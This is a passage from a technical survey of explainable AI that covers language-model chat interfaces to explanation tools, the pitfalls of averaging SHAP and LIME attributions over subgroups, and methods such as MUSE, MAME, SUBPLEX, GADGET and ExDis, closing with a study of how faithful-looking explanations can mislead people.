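A simpler design has the language model answer without tools. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Conversational Explanations*. In their earlier 2023 study, a hidden human expert had answered people's questions about explanations of image classifiers. They now replaced the expert with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images. They gave the model a description of the classifier and the explanation method, and one example explanation, but it could not run the classifier or the method.

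Three annotators judged 30 of the language model's replies, ten for each of three kinds of question. They rated 70% to 77% of the replies as factually correct, depending on the kind of question. The researchers then trained the model on practice conversations it had generated, after a second program had removed statements that looked false. That program was only 79.5% accurate, but the training still raised the share of correct replies to between 80% and 87%.

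The filter removed some practice conversations that contained false statements. In one, a user asks whether Grad-CAM, the heat-map method, has any limitations, and the language model replies that it has none. In another, the model says that LIME produces classifications and not probabilities. A beginner would struggle to recognise either statement as false, and the first encourages the overconfidence that explanation tools should prevent. People who chatted with the original LLaVA-1.5 came to trust the explanations slightly more, by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, even though it got about a quarter of its answers wrong. With the improved version, trust rose by 0.9 points. Participants also got better at picking the most accurate classifier, so the answers were useful on the whole.

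LLaVA-1.5 is an old and fairly weak model, and current ones make fewer elementary mistakes about well-known methods. But a language model's general knowledge cannot replace running the model being explained. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants asked how the classifier would label an image if important parts of the animal were hidden, and wanted to see an explanation for that case. Answering that reliably requires hiding those parts and running the classifier again. Similarly, even a language model that can describe SHAP accurately cannot provide the SHAP values for a particular loan applicant unless some software computes them.

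When the language model makes the prediction itself, for example by reading a borrower's details and judging whether they will repay, a user can ask it why. The language model writes these reasons as it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what produced the prediction. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) check this by asking the language model whether each feature counts for the outcome, against it or neither, and comparing the answers with SHAP values for its predictions. Computing these values takes about 440 runs for a borrower described by 21 features. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* treats a disagreement as a warning sign. A disagreement does not prove that the stated reasons are false, since SHAP values depend on the reference population and a feature may not have a single direction.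 A language model's reasons for its own prediction are best treated as a hypothesis, which a user can test by changing the feature it names and asking for a new prediction.

### How often tool calling goes wrong

Tool calling prevents made-up SHAP values only if the language model requests the right tool, for the right case, and reports the result correctly. Barbu and colleagues tested the first two requirements with 343 messages about the heart disease model. Another language model generated most of the messages from handwritten examples, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The table shows how often the weakest and the strongest of six language models responded correctly. A response was correct if the model requested the right tools with the right inputs, or requested none when none was suitable.

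| Type of message | Messages | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98 | 70% | 95% |
| Rephrased question or feature name | 33 | 76% | 97% |
| Question that relies on an earlier message | 38 | 61% | 95% |
| Question with a necessary detail missing | 34 | 50% | 91% |
| Question that no tool can answer | 25 | 64% | 92% |
| Question that conflicts with the conversation | 15 | 13% | 87% |
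| All messages, including other types | 343 | 72% | 90% |

None of the six was among the strongest language models available in late 2026, and those would probably do better. But a hospital may well choose a smaller model for its speed or cost, as Barbu and colleagues did.

The best models handled direct and follow-up questions about equally well, a clear improvement on TalkToModel. They still had difficulty with questions that called for no tool. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers used in their study with people, requested a tool for nine of the 25 questions that no tool could answer. When asked about treatment or prognosis, some models ran several explanations of the patient's prediction, none of which could answer the question.

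When a user forgot to say which patient they meant, some models chose patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. This may be the most dangerous error, because the numbers in the answer are real but belong to another patient. Models also sometimes requested tools that don't exist, but those requests should fail, and even the worst model made them in only 2% of cases.

The model that was best at not guessing, a version of Google's Gemma 4, was too cautious with questions that relied on an earlier message. It got only 71% of them right, while two less cautious models got 95%. Developers may therefore have to choose between a system that sometimes asks unnecessary questions and one that sometimes guesses.

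Nguyen and colleagues found that SimXAI selected the right tool for 86% of 462 single questions and for 88% to 96% of the questions in three small sets of conversations. Their scoring was more lenient than that of Barbu and colleagues because it ignored the inputs, so a request about the wrong patient would still count as correct.

SimXAI's language model also writes the final reply, so it can misreport a result that the code computed correctly. Nguyen and colleagues checked its replies to 71 questions against the output the tools should have returned. That output fully supported 93.6% of the replies in one domain and 91.5% in the other. The rest misstated something or added a claim the output didn't support. TalkToModel's templates rule out this type of error but make its replies stiffer.

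As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a reply can also repeat a tool's output perfectly and still mislead. Their measure does not test whether the explanation matches the model. Of the systems described here, only TalkToModel compares several explanations before it replies, and its score covers only the ranking.

Finally, a chat can obscure which system made the prediction. When Barbu and colleagues asked five participants to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite". A small decision tree made the predictions, and Gemini only handled the conversation. Someone who confuses the two may trust a diagnosis because the chat is articulate, even though the tree was wrong for one in five test patients.

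## Why averaging single explanations does not explain a subgroup

Most of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 wanted explanations for groups of people, but LIME and SHAP provide only local ones. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, warn that people may misuse local explanations to form a general picture of a model. One could try to explain a group by averaging the explanations of every case in it. Scientists already do this for whole datasets, often to decide which features they can discard.

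### How an average hides an effect

Suppose a policy researcher asks how loan length affects applicants with long loans. In the loan model, a long loan helps self-employed applicants and hurts salaried ones. SHAP, with all applicants as the reference population, gives these results:

| Applicants with long loans | Attribution to loan length |
|---|---|
| Self-employed | +0.1 |
| Salaried | −0.1 |
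| Average of both | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.1 |

The average of 0 makes loan length look irrelevant, although switching to a short loan would change each applicant's score by 0.4. The average absolute value shows that loan length matters but not in which direction. Splitting the group by employment recovers both the size and the direction, but the researcher has to know to split on employment.

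*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) calls this loss of information "aggregation bias" and attributes it mainly to interactions between features. In the paper's example, a model predicts hourly bike rentals, and the average curve for time of day hides the difference between its effect on working days and on days off.

Signed SHAP values can also cancel out when averaged, even without any interaction, because SHAP measures each person against an average. If a higher income raises everyone's score equally, people with above-average incomes get positive attributions and people with below-average incomes get negative ones. For any model, the features' average signed SHAP values add up to the group's average prediction minus the base value. If the group is also the reference population, that sum is zero.

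A signed average therefore explains only why a group's average score differs from the reference population's, which is not what the policy researcher wanted to know. Applicants with long loans score 0.5 on average, the same as everyone else, so there is no difference to explain.

The same thing happens with real data. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023) averages Shapley values over students whose mothers had only primary education. Father's education showed no clear pattern because it counted in favour of some of these students and against others.

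Averages of LIME coefficients are even harder to interpret, because each coefficient refers to the bin that one case falls into. The age coefficient for a 70-year-old describes the effect of being roughly 70, and the one for a 30-year-old describes the effect of being roughly 30, so their average doesn't describe the effect of age on anyone's prediction.

Even an average absolute SHAP value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a two-feature model for data in which all real cases lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero for every real case, yet the prediction depends on it. This can happen because SHAP combines feature values from different cases, so it runs the model on points outside the ring, where the output can be anything.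 They proved that the problem disappears if the average is taken over cases made by shuffling each column of the data separately. But many of those cases describe people who could not exist, so the average shows whether a feature is safe to discard, not how the model treats a real group.

### Choosing whom to compare the group with

SHAP values also depend on the reference population, and choosing a different population means answering a different question. The table shows this for the self-employed applicant with a long loan, who scores 0.7. The base value is 0.5 each time.

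| Compared with | Employment | Loan length | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +0.1 | +0.1 | Why does she score higher than the average applicant? |
| Self-employed applicants | 0 | +0.2 | Why does she score higher than the average self-employed applicant? |
| Applicants with long loans | +0.2 | 0 | Why does she score higher than the average applicant with a long loan? |

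If everyone in the comparison has the same value for a feature, that feature's attribution is always zero. If a hospital compares women only with other women, the attribution to sex is zero even if the model adds 20 percentage points to every woman's risk. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination therefore needs a reference population that includes men. But a doctor who wonders why the model rates some women over 65 as riskier than others should compare them with other women over 65.

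*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise recommends choosing the reference population to fit the question. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example from Lending Club, an American lender. Their model put a high-income borrower's risk of default at 0.28, too high for a loan. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons, but the first would have led the borrower to think the other three features were irrelevant to the rejection.

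The average score that people are compared with, called the base value, may also be one that nobody has, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. In the loan model, the average is 0.5, but every applicant scores either 0.3 or 0.7.

Merrick and Taly proved that a single SHAP value is itself an average. It is the mean of the attributions computed against each member of the reference population separately. The loan length of the applicant in the table gets +0.4 when compared with a self-employed applicant with a short loan, and 0 when compared with each of the other three kinds of applicant, so the average is +0.1.

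Effects can cancel at this stage too. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bike rentals in one hour by comparing it with other hours, one at a time. The time of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, because its large positive and negative values nearly cancelled out. In more than 60% of the comparisons, the time of day had the largest attribution of any feature.

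They found a similar pattern for a well-educated person whose predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was surprisingly low. Education had an average attribution of −0.01, but when they sorted the reference population into five clusters, it contributed +0.08 compared with 28% of people and −0.47 compared with another 2%. SHAP values are already averages that may hide such differences, and averaging them over a subgroup adds a second round of averaging.

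A broad reference population also makes a group's explanation depend on people outside the group. In an experiment in *VARSHAP* (2025), only the behaviour of a distant group changed, and conditions around the case under study stayed the same, yet one of that case's two SHAP values went from positive to negative. This follows from what SHAP measures, because the average used for comparison had changed, though the paper treats it as a flaw in SHAP. Similarly, if a hospital updates how its model treats children, the explanations for women over 65 could change too.

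### Small groups and groups found by searching

An average over a subgroup is uncertain for two reasons: the software uses only a sample of the reference population, and the group itself may have few members. For the first, Merrick and Taly calculate a 95% confidence interval from the attributions against each reference row:

average ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √N

where N is the number of rows. With 100 rows, the interval for the time of day in the bike example ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, it narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1.

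In the loan model, the average attribution to loan length is 0 over all applicants with long loans, but the average over a small group can differ. If a researcher averages over only eight of these applicants, picked at random, there is a 29% chance that at least six have the same type of employment. The average would then be at least 0.05 away from zero, and the researcher might conclude that long loans generally help or hurt.

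Confidence intervals can also show whether two groups really differ. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) divides the variation in house prices among features, which is a different task from explaining single predictions. In 2019, distance from the city centre accounted for 0.19 of the variation among homes within 25 km of it (95% interval 0.15 to 0.23) and 0.03 among those further out (0.02 to 0.05). The difference is clear because these intervals do not overlap. For land size, the figures were 0.09 and 0.14, but the intervals overlapped.

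Average absolute values are harder to handle because random errors no longer cancel, so a feature with no effect gets a positive average if the individual estimates are noisy. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, study this average for people who use a model only to learn about the world, such as which symptoms go with a disease. They found no existing method for putting confidence intervals on it. Simply averaging a fitted model's values gives a biased result because the model's errors carry over, so they developed corrected estimates.

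TalkToModel averages the features' ranks instead of their attributions. In the diabetes conversation, it gave BMI an average rank of 2.86, with a 95% interval of 2.685 to 3.035. Ranks keep a few extreme patients from dominating the result, but they discard the size and sign of each attribution. Suppose feature A contributes 0.02 for each of ten patients, while feature B contributes 0.01 for nine of them and 0.50 for the tenth. A has the better average rank, 1.1 against 1.9, but B's average contribution is about three times as large because of the tenth patient, whom a doctor would probably want to know about.

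Groups that software finds by searching the data need even more caution. In the same conversation, the user asks which patients the model tends to get wrong, and TalkToModel lists three groups. The model was wrong for 33 of 53 patients (62.3%) in the first, five of eight (62.5%) in the second and both patients in the third. Five errors in eight patients are compatible with a true error rate from about 24% to 91%.

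Even that range is too optimistic, because the software was looking for groups with many errors. If a model is wrong for a quarter of all patients and someone checks 100 separate groups of eight, two or three groups will contain at least five errors by chance. The usual safeguard is to search for groups in one part of the data and measure them in another. A doctor who names the group before seeing any results also avoids the problem, as long as she doesn't try many groups and report only the most striking one.

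### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Averaging also assumes that the individual explanations are about equally good for everyone. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations revealed this for men but listed fever and heart rate for women, doctors would distrust the model's bad advice about men but follow its equally bad advice about women.

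In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured how much fidelity differs between groups. They trained a neural network and a simpler logistic regression on each of four datasets, which covered income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They checked how often LIME's linear model gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the model it explained, then compared the group with the lowest agreement to the average.

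In six of the eight combinations, LIME's fidelity for the worst-off group was at most 2 percentage points below its average. For the neural network on incomes, the worst-off sex was 6.9 points below average. For the neural network on bar exams, which had five racial groups, the gap was 21.4 points. Someone who checked only the average would have missed these two gaps, because LIME's average fidelity was above 85% in all eight combinations. Simple models that imitate the whole model had gaps of up to 13.5 points.

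SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its attributions always add up to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the explanation used only some of the features, and practitioners mostly look at the top few.

Dai and colleagues used a stricter test. They added a little noise to every feature except the five that the explanation ranked highest. If the prediction moved a lot, the explanation had left out something important. The result differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks. SHAP failed this test more often than LIME. Both studies can be right, because attributions can add up correctly even when the top-ranked features aren't the ones the prediction is most sensitive to.

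Dai and colleagues also compared how stable, consistent and short the explanations were. Across all measures, 18.5% of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance would produce about 5%. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports much higher rates for differences between genders, 59% of combinations for SHAP and 57% for LIME. The rate evidently depends on the models, data and measures, so a hospital can't assume that any of these rates applies to its model.

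The causes of these gaps in fidelity are only partly clear. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME had lower fidelity for minority patients. The researchers attributed this to the small number of such patients in the training data. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-explained group was not always the minority, and that gaps remained after they trained the models on equal numbers from each group. A version of LIME that gives extra weight to the cases it gets wrong reduced the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets.

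Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. As the difference in explanation fidelity between men and women grew, so did the difference in how often the officer decided correctly for each group. The officer's behaviour was based on an experiment with another task, so the simulation shows how harm could arise but not how much occurs.

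Putting explanations into words can add further differences between groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests language models that turn SHAP results into text. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a drawback. Smaller models tended to describe such features as drawbacks, so groups in which these feature values were more common received more false explanations. The study found 19 group differences in accuracy, none of them in the two strongest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1.

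### When an average is enough

An average works well if a feature doesn't interact with any other. Herbinger and colleagues express this as a prediction that splits into two parts, one that depends only on that feature and one that depends only on the other features. Changing the feature then has the same effect on everyone's prediction, so one average curve describes the whole group. They also provide a statistical test for interactions.

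Few complex models are free of interactions, but many features interact so weakly that an average is good enough. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that measures how far the curves for individual cases stray from the average curve. In the paper's bike-rental model, time of day was the most important feature and also the one whose individual curves strayed furthest from the average. The model predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variation in the model's predictions. Splitting the curves for two features, time of day and temperature, raised this to 90.2%, so a single curve was adequate for the other nine.

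These percentages cover the whole dataset, so the curves can still describe a small group badly. The simplest check for a particular group, recommended by Merrick and Taly, is to look at the spread of its attributions before relying on their mean. If nearly all have the same sign and a similar size, as they do for self-employed applicants with long loans, the average is a fair summary. If they fall on both sides of zero, the group probably contains people whom the model treats differently, or people with high and low values of the same feature. Plotting each person's attribution against the feature's value helps distinguish these two cases.

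## Methods that find and explain subgroups

A researcher who suspects that an average hides differences within a group still has to find the right way to split the group. Several methods search for such splits and explain each resulting subgroup. One respondent in the 2022 interviews knew of only one, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for classifiers, models that return a decision such as "approve" or "refuse". Lakkaraju also led the 2022 interviews.

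### MUSE: rules inside rules

MUSE takes a table of cases and the model's decision on each one. It imitates these decisions with if-then rules on two levels. An outer condition defines a subgroup, and the inner rules approximate the model within it. For the loan model, the result could look like this:

- If the applicant is self-employed:
  - if the loan is long, approve;
  - if the loan is short, refuse.
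- If the applicant is salaried:
  - if the loan is long, refuse;
  - if the loan is short, approve.

Each rule consists of an outer condition, an inner condition and a decision. If several rules apply to a case, the software uses the one that agrees with the model most often. If none applies, it uses the model's most common decision among the cases that no rule covers.

MUSE searches for the set of rules R with the highest total score

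λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

where the weights λ set how much each of five goals counts. The table shows what the five terms measure, for the four rules above and for a shorter version that keeps only the two rules about self-employed applicants.

| Term | What it measures | Goal | Four rules | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Conditions, counting the outer one again for each inner rule | Few | 8 | 4 |
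| f₂ | Features that appear in both outer and inner conditions | Few | 0 | 0 |
| f₃ | Cases to which more than one rule applies | Few | 0 | 0 |
| f₄ | Cases to which at least one rule applies | Many | All | Half |
| f₅ | Cases where a rule contradicts the model | Few | 0 | 0 |

As measured by f₅, the shorter version never contradicts the model, because f₅ counts only cases that a rule covers. Only f₄ penalises it for leaving out the salaried applicants. If the bank applied the default decision to those applicants, the decision would match the model for half of them, and the shorter version would then match the model for 75% of all applicants.

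In the published experiments, a set could also have at most 20 rules and five subgroups, and each condition could combine at most seven simple tests, such as "age is at least 50".

To find a good set, the software first lists every combination of tests that holds for at least 1% of the cases. It starts with the best single rule, then removes rules or exchanges them for new ones as long as the score rises noticeably. It repeats this search on the remaining candidates and keeps the best result. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore use this kind of search, which provably reaches at least about a fifth of the highest possible score.

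That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. MUSE keeps the score positive by subtracting each count that should be low from a very large upper bound, so even an empty set of rules would score far more than a fifth of the maximum unless the weights are extreme.

A user can name the features that define the subgroups, and MUSE then allows only those features in the outer conditions. A policy researcher who asks about loan length would get one group with long loans and one with short loans. The rules for the group with long loans would be to approve self-employed applicants and refuse salaried ones, the interaction that an average attribution of zero hides.

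But the user names only the features, and the software chooses the values. A doctor who wants to know about women over 65 can name age and sex, and may get rules for women over 50 instead. A group that makes up less than 1% of the data can't appear at all.

The rules also describe decisions, not scores. If the bank approved everyone who scored at least 0.2, it would approve all four kinds of applicant. The best set of rules would then just be "approve everyone", even though changing the loan length would still move each score by 0.4.

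### How well MUSE worked

The main experiment used records of about 33,000 people, some diagnosed with depression, and a neural network that predicted the diagnosis. With an average of ten tests per rule, MUSE matched the network's decision for about 80% of people. Two older kinds of rule list, and a version of LIME that used rules, needed at least 20 tests per rule to do as well. Even so, a rule with ten tests is not easy to read.

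MUSE also had an advantage when the user named features. The obvious alternative is to divide the data by every combination of those features and then fit rules to each part. MUSE matched the fidelity of two versions of this approach with 22% and 38% fewer rules.

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method, called BETA. BETA matched about 85% of the black-box model's decisions with five subgroups, while LIME needed about 20 local models to match the same share.

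In the user study, 33 people each saw one of three kinds of rules and answered five questions about the neural network. One question was whether they could be sure the network would call a 65-year-old woman healthy. Another 11 people saw MUSE rules whose outer conditions used the features in the question, such as smoking and exercise.

| Rules shown | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
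| Decision list (a chain of if, else if, else) | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| Decision set (unordered rules on one level) | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| MUSE with the question's features outside | 98.3% | 78.3 |

Each row covers about 11 people who answered five questions each, so the last two percentages differ by only about two answers. The difference in time is more convincing. But the researchers chose the features to match each question, so participants never had to decide what to ask for. The correct answers also came from the rules, not the network. The study therefore shows that people could read the rules quickly, which matters less if the rules describe the network incorrectly for many patients.

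Another 12 people compared MUSE with LIME, and all preferred MUSE for answering such questions. The researchers asked only for a preference because the questions were almost impossible to answer with LIME, which doesn't specify which cases each local explanation applies to.

### Trees that run from one case to all cases

Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, start with explanations of single cases and merge them step by step. Their method, MAME, needs the model, a set of cases and a local method such as LIME. It chooses a list of coefficients θᵢ for each case i so as to minimise

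Σᵢ [ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) · (f(z) − θᵢ · z)² + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ ] + β Σ wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

Here f is the model, z is an artificial case near the real case xᵢ, and ψ gives closer cases more weight. The squared term keeps each explanation faithful to the model, and the α term pushes small coefficients to zero. The last term penalises differences between the explanations of linked cases i and j. When β is zero, every case has its own explanation. As β increases, the explanations of linked cases merge into groups, until one explanation covers the whole dataset. These merges form a tree with individual cases at the bottom and a global explanation at the top.

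The links wᵢⱼ strongly influence the groups. Experts can supply them by naming cases that should have similar explanations. In the published tests on public data, the software instead sorted the cases by predicted score and linked neighbours in the sorted list. When features interact, this can link cases that have opposite explanations. For example, a self-employed applicant with a long loan and a salaried applicant with a short one both score 0.7, so the software could link them. But with the ±1 coding of the loan model, each feature has a local coefficient of +0.2 for the first applicant and −0.2 for the second. Merging their explanations would give both features a coefficient of zero.

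Ramamurthy and colleagues tried MAME on a neural network that predicted a type of pump failure at 2,500 oil wells. An expert chose the level of the tree with four groups because the pumps came mainly from four manufacturers. The expert recognised two of the groups. Both contained mostly the same type of pump, but the pumps in one group came from the two manufacturers with the more productive pumps. In a second trial, the expert specified which pumps should have similar explanations. Two of the four resulting groups again made sense, while the other two were small and mixed.

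MAME doesn't attach a condition to a group, so an expert had to work out what the pumps had in common. Experts may also find a plausible explanation for a meaningless group, and the case study did not test for that, for example by including random groups.

In a second test, 30 data scientists from three technology companies each used one of three methods, with ten people per method. They saw four groups of loan applicants, along with the features that mattered in each group and the model's average predicted probability of repayment. For each of ten new applicants, they guessed which group was the most similar and what probability the model would predict. Those using MAME picked the right group about seven times out of ten, while those using the other two methods did so fewer than three times out of ten, which is close to guessing.

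Ramamurthy and colleagues call the error in the predicted probabilities very low. The mean squared error with MAME was 0.036, which corresponds to a typical error of about 19 percentage points. This was much lower than with the other methods, but it is still large for someone deciding on a loan.

### Grouping attributions on a screen

SUBPLEX leaves more of the work to the user. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) developed *SUBPLEX* with a retail finance company for data scientists who write their analyses in Python. The user first computes feature attributions for every case with LIME or a similar method and supplies them as a table. A standard clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar attributions. The screen displays the cases as dots on a map, next to bar charts of each group's average attributions. Users can draw a line around some dots to turn them into a new group.

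In one trial, a data scientist at the company explored a neural network that accepted or rejected 6,600 credit applicants. The network's decisions depended on different features in each of five groups, such as recent credit inquiries, the age of the accounts or missed payments. Another group had no significant attributions, and he removed it while cleaning the data. This made the charts easier to read but left the network's decisions about those applicants unexplained.

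Chan and colleagues then interviewed five other data scientists, who each spent an hour with the system. Comparing groups gave them ideas about what might be wrong with the model, such as overfitting, and they often looked into the unusual cases at the edges of the map. But most distrusted the map. They asked where its axes were, and one said, "what does this space actually means". Several wanted to export the numbers and check them with their own code.

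They had good reason to be careful, because SUBPLEX makes groups easier to see by drawing their members closer together than their attributions alone would put them. A clear gap on the map therefore comes partly from the drawing method. The bar charts also show averages, so positive and negative attributions in a group can cancel out. The interviews collected impressions and did not measure whether anyone understood the model correctly.

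### One simple model for each described group

Subgroup discovery is a branch of data mining that looks for groups with a short description, such as "incidents at the weekend". Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues used it at a French software company in *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (2021). A neural network there predicts which of 30 teams should handle each report of a computer problem. Engineers on call can't study a separate explanation for every report, so the researchers wanted a few explanations that would each cover many reports.

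1. For each report, the software generates 250 similar artificial reports and runs the neural network on them. It preserves the correlations between features, which LIME's standard procedure ignores.
2. It puts all the real reports in one group and fits a linear model to the network's predictions for their artificial neighbours.
3. It tries every way to split a group in two by the value of one feature, and fits a new linear model to each half.
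4. It keeps the split that reduces the total squared error the most, and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of groups or finds no improvement.

Explaining 2,000 reports in 25 groups, with one linear model per group, was almost as faithful as explaining each report separately. The 25 models scored 0.87 out of 1 for how well they reproduced the network's first choice of team, and the separate explanations scored 0.88. One group consisted of reports whose summaries mentioned "stock" but not "stats". For that group, the network most often predicted the company's stock team, and "expenses" and "cost" were among the words that mattered.

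This type of explanation would suit the loan model. After one split by employment, the score depends only on loan length, so a linear model describes each group perfectly.

The linear models can also reveal oddities. In one group, the word "functionality" counted in favour of a team when it appeared in the title of a report and against it when it appeared in the summary. But the method can't determine how many groups to use. Remil and colleagues proved that an extra split never increases the error, so someone has to decide when a further improvement is too small to matter. They chose 25 groups because the error fell much more slowly beyond that number. They don't report any test with the engineers.

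### Splitting where an effect changes

The methods described so far group cases that a single simple rule or model can explain. Herbinger and colleagues instead look for groups in which each feature has a similar effect on every case. Their method, GADGET, takes the cases, the model, the features of interest and a way of measuring effects, such as ICE curves or SHAP values. It tries splitting the cases by feature values and keeps the splits that make the individual effects within each group as similar as possible.

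In the loan model, the ICE curves for loan length rise for self-employed applicants and fall for salaried ones. Every curve is 0.2 from the average curve at both ends. After a split by employment, each curve matches its group's average exactly. The equivalent split in the bike-rental data is between working days and other days.

An earlier method from the same team, REPID, worked on one feature at a time and generally found different groups for each, so a user who cared about three features had to keep track of three ways of dividing the data. GADGET finds one set of groups for several features. Herbinger and colleagues also warn against clustering ICE curves first and describing the clusters afterwards, because their earlier work showed that this can mislead.

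When GADGET uses ICE curves and features are correlated, it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may not exist. It can avoid this by using another measure of effects. Hundreds of features would also produce hundreds of plots, so the researchers suggest filtering the features first. Effect curves also don't directly explain why the model rates certain women over 65 as high risk, a rating that may depend on features that hardly vary within that group.

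Even good explanations of separate groups can be hard to remember together. Bo and colleagues criticise MUSE because different groups can have rules about different features, and MAME because its linear models can change a lot from one level to the next. Their own method explains typical cases with a linear model, and unusual cases with the same model plus a few adjustments. For example, an extra bathroom might add $17,000 to the predicted price of most houses, and a further $51,000 if the house is large.

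The table compares the five main methods. Remil and colleagues call theirs SplitSD4X.

| Method | What goes in | Who chooses the groups | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Cases and the model's decisions | Software, from features the user may name | Described groups with if-then rules |
| MAME | Cases, the model and a local method | Software; the user picks the level and may link cases | A tree of groups without descriptions, with linear explanations |
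| SUBPLEX | Attributions for every case | Software first, then the user by hand | A map of groups and their average attributions |
| SplitSD4X | Cases and the model | Software, up to a number the user sets | Described groups with a linear model each |
| GADGET | Cases, the model and a measure of effects | Software, for features the user selects | Described groups with effect curves |

### Causal explanations of differences between groups

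A policy researcher may already know which two groups to compare, and want to know where they differ most and why. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) presents ExDis, a system for such questions. It takes a dataset, two groups, an outcome and a causal graph (a diagram of which features influence which others). It returns several parts of the population, each with a factor that affects the two groups differently.

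In an example about pay in the technology industry, analysts earn $106,000 on average and back-end developers earn $96,000. ExDis looks for large parts of the population that contribute to this gap. One is white people aged 25 to 34. In this group, six to eight years of professional coding experience adds $44,000 to an analyst's pay but only $10,000 to a developer's.

These are estimates of causes, not just differences between averages. People with more coding experience may also differ in education or role, which affect pay as well. ExDis therefore compares people who are alike in those respects:

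effect = E_Z [ E(O | T = 1, Z, ψ) − E(O | T = 0, Z, ψ) ]

O is the outcome, T is 1 for people with the factor and 0 for the rest, ψ is the part of the population, and Z is the other features that influence both T and O. The causal graph determines what belongs in Z. If the graph omits something important, such as where people live, the estimate can be wrong.

ExDis also requires each part of the population to be reasonably large and limits how much the parts overlap. It can find subgroups where a difference seen in the whole population reverses. In American health data, men were less likely than others to feel nervous often (37% against 45%). But among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctor had told them to exercise, men were more likely to feel nervous often (47% against 43%). Like any subgroup found by searching, this one needs to be checked on new data.

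The examples concern real outcomes such as pay and health, not a model's predictions. Predictions could go in the outcome column instead, but the causal graph would then have to describe what the model uses, which is often what the user wants to find out.

### Faithful rules that mislead

None of the tests described so far involved doctors or policy researchers like those who asked for subgroup explanations in 2022. The participants in the MAME and SUBPLEX studies were mostly data scientists, and the MUSE paper doesn't give its participants' occupations. The closest match is a group of law students who took part in an experiment that showed the main danger of these methods.

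In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked whether an explanation could match a model's decisions almost perfectly and still make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. The model had to predict who would flee or commit another crime.

They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 features such a model should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether the defendant had ever failed to appear in court.

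The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored both features the students wanted. One of its rules rated Black men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was itself a set of two-level rules, so people could read it directly. It was right for 83% of the defendants in a test sample.

Finally, they used an altered version of MUSE to write three explanations of this model. The software could exclude chosen features from the rules and favor others. One rule in the most misleading explanation rated a person charged with a serious crime as risky if they had previously been arrested and had previously failed to appear in court. That explanation did not mention race or gender.

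Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
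| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between the first two rows and the last two is too large to be easily explained by chance. The students' comments show that they mainly looked for race and gender. They trusted the model when these were missing, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

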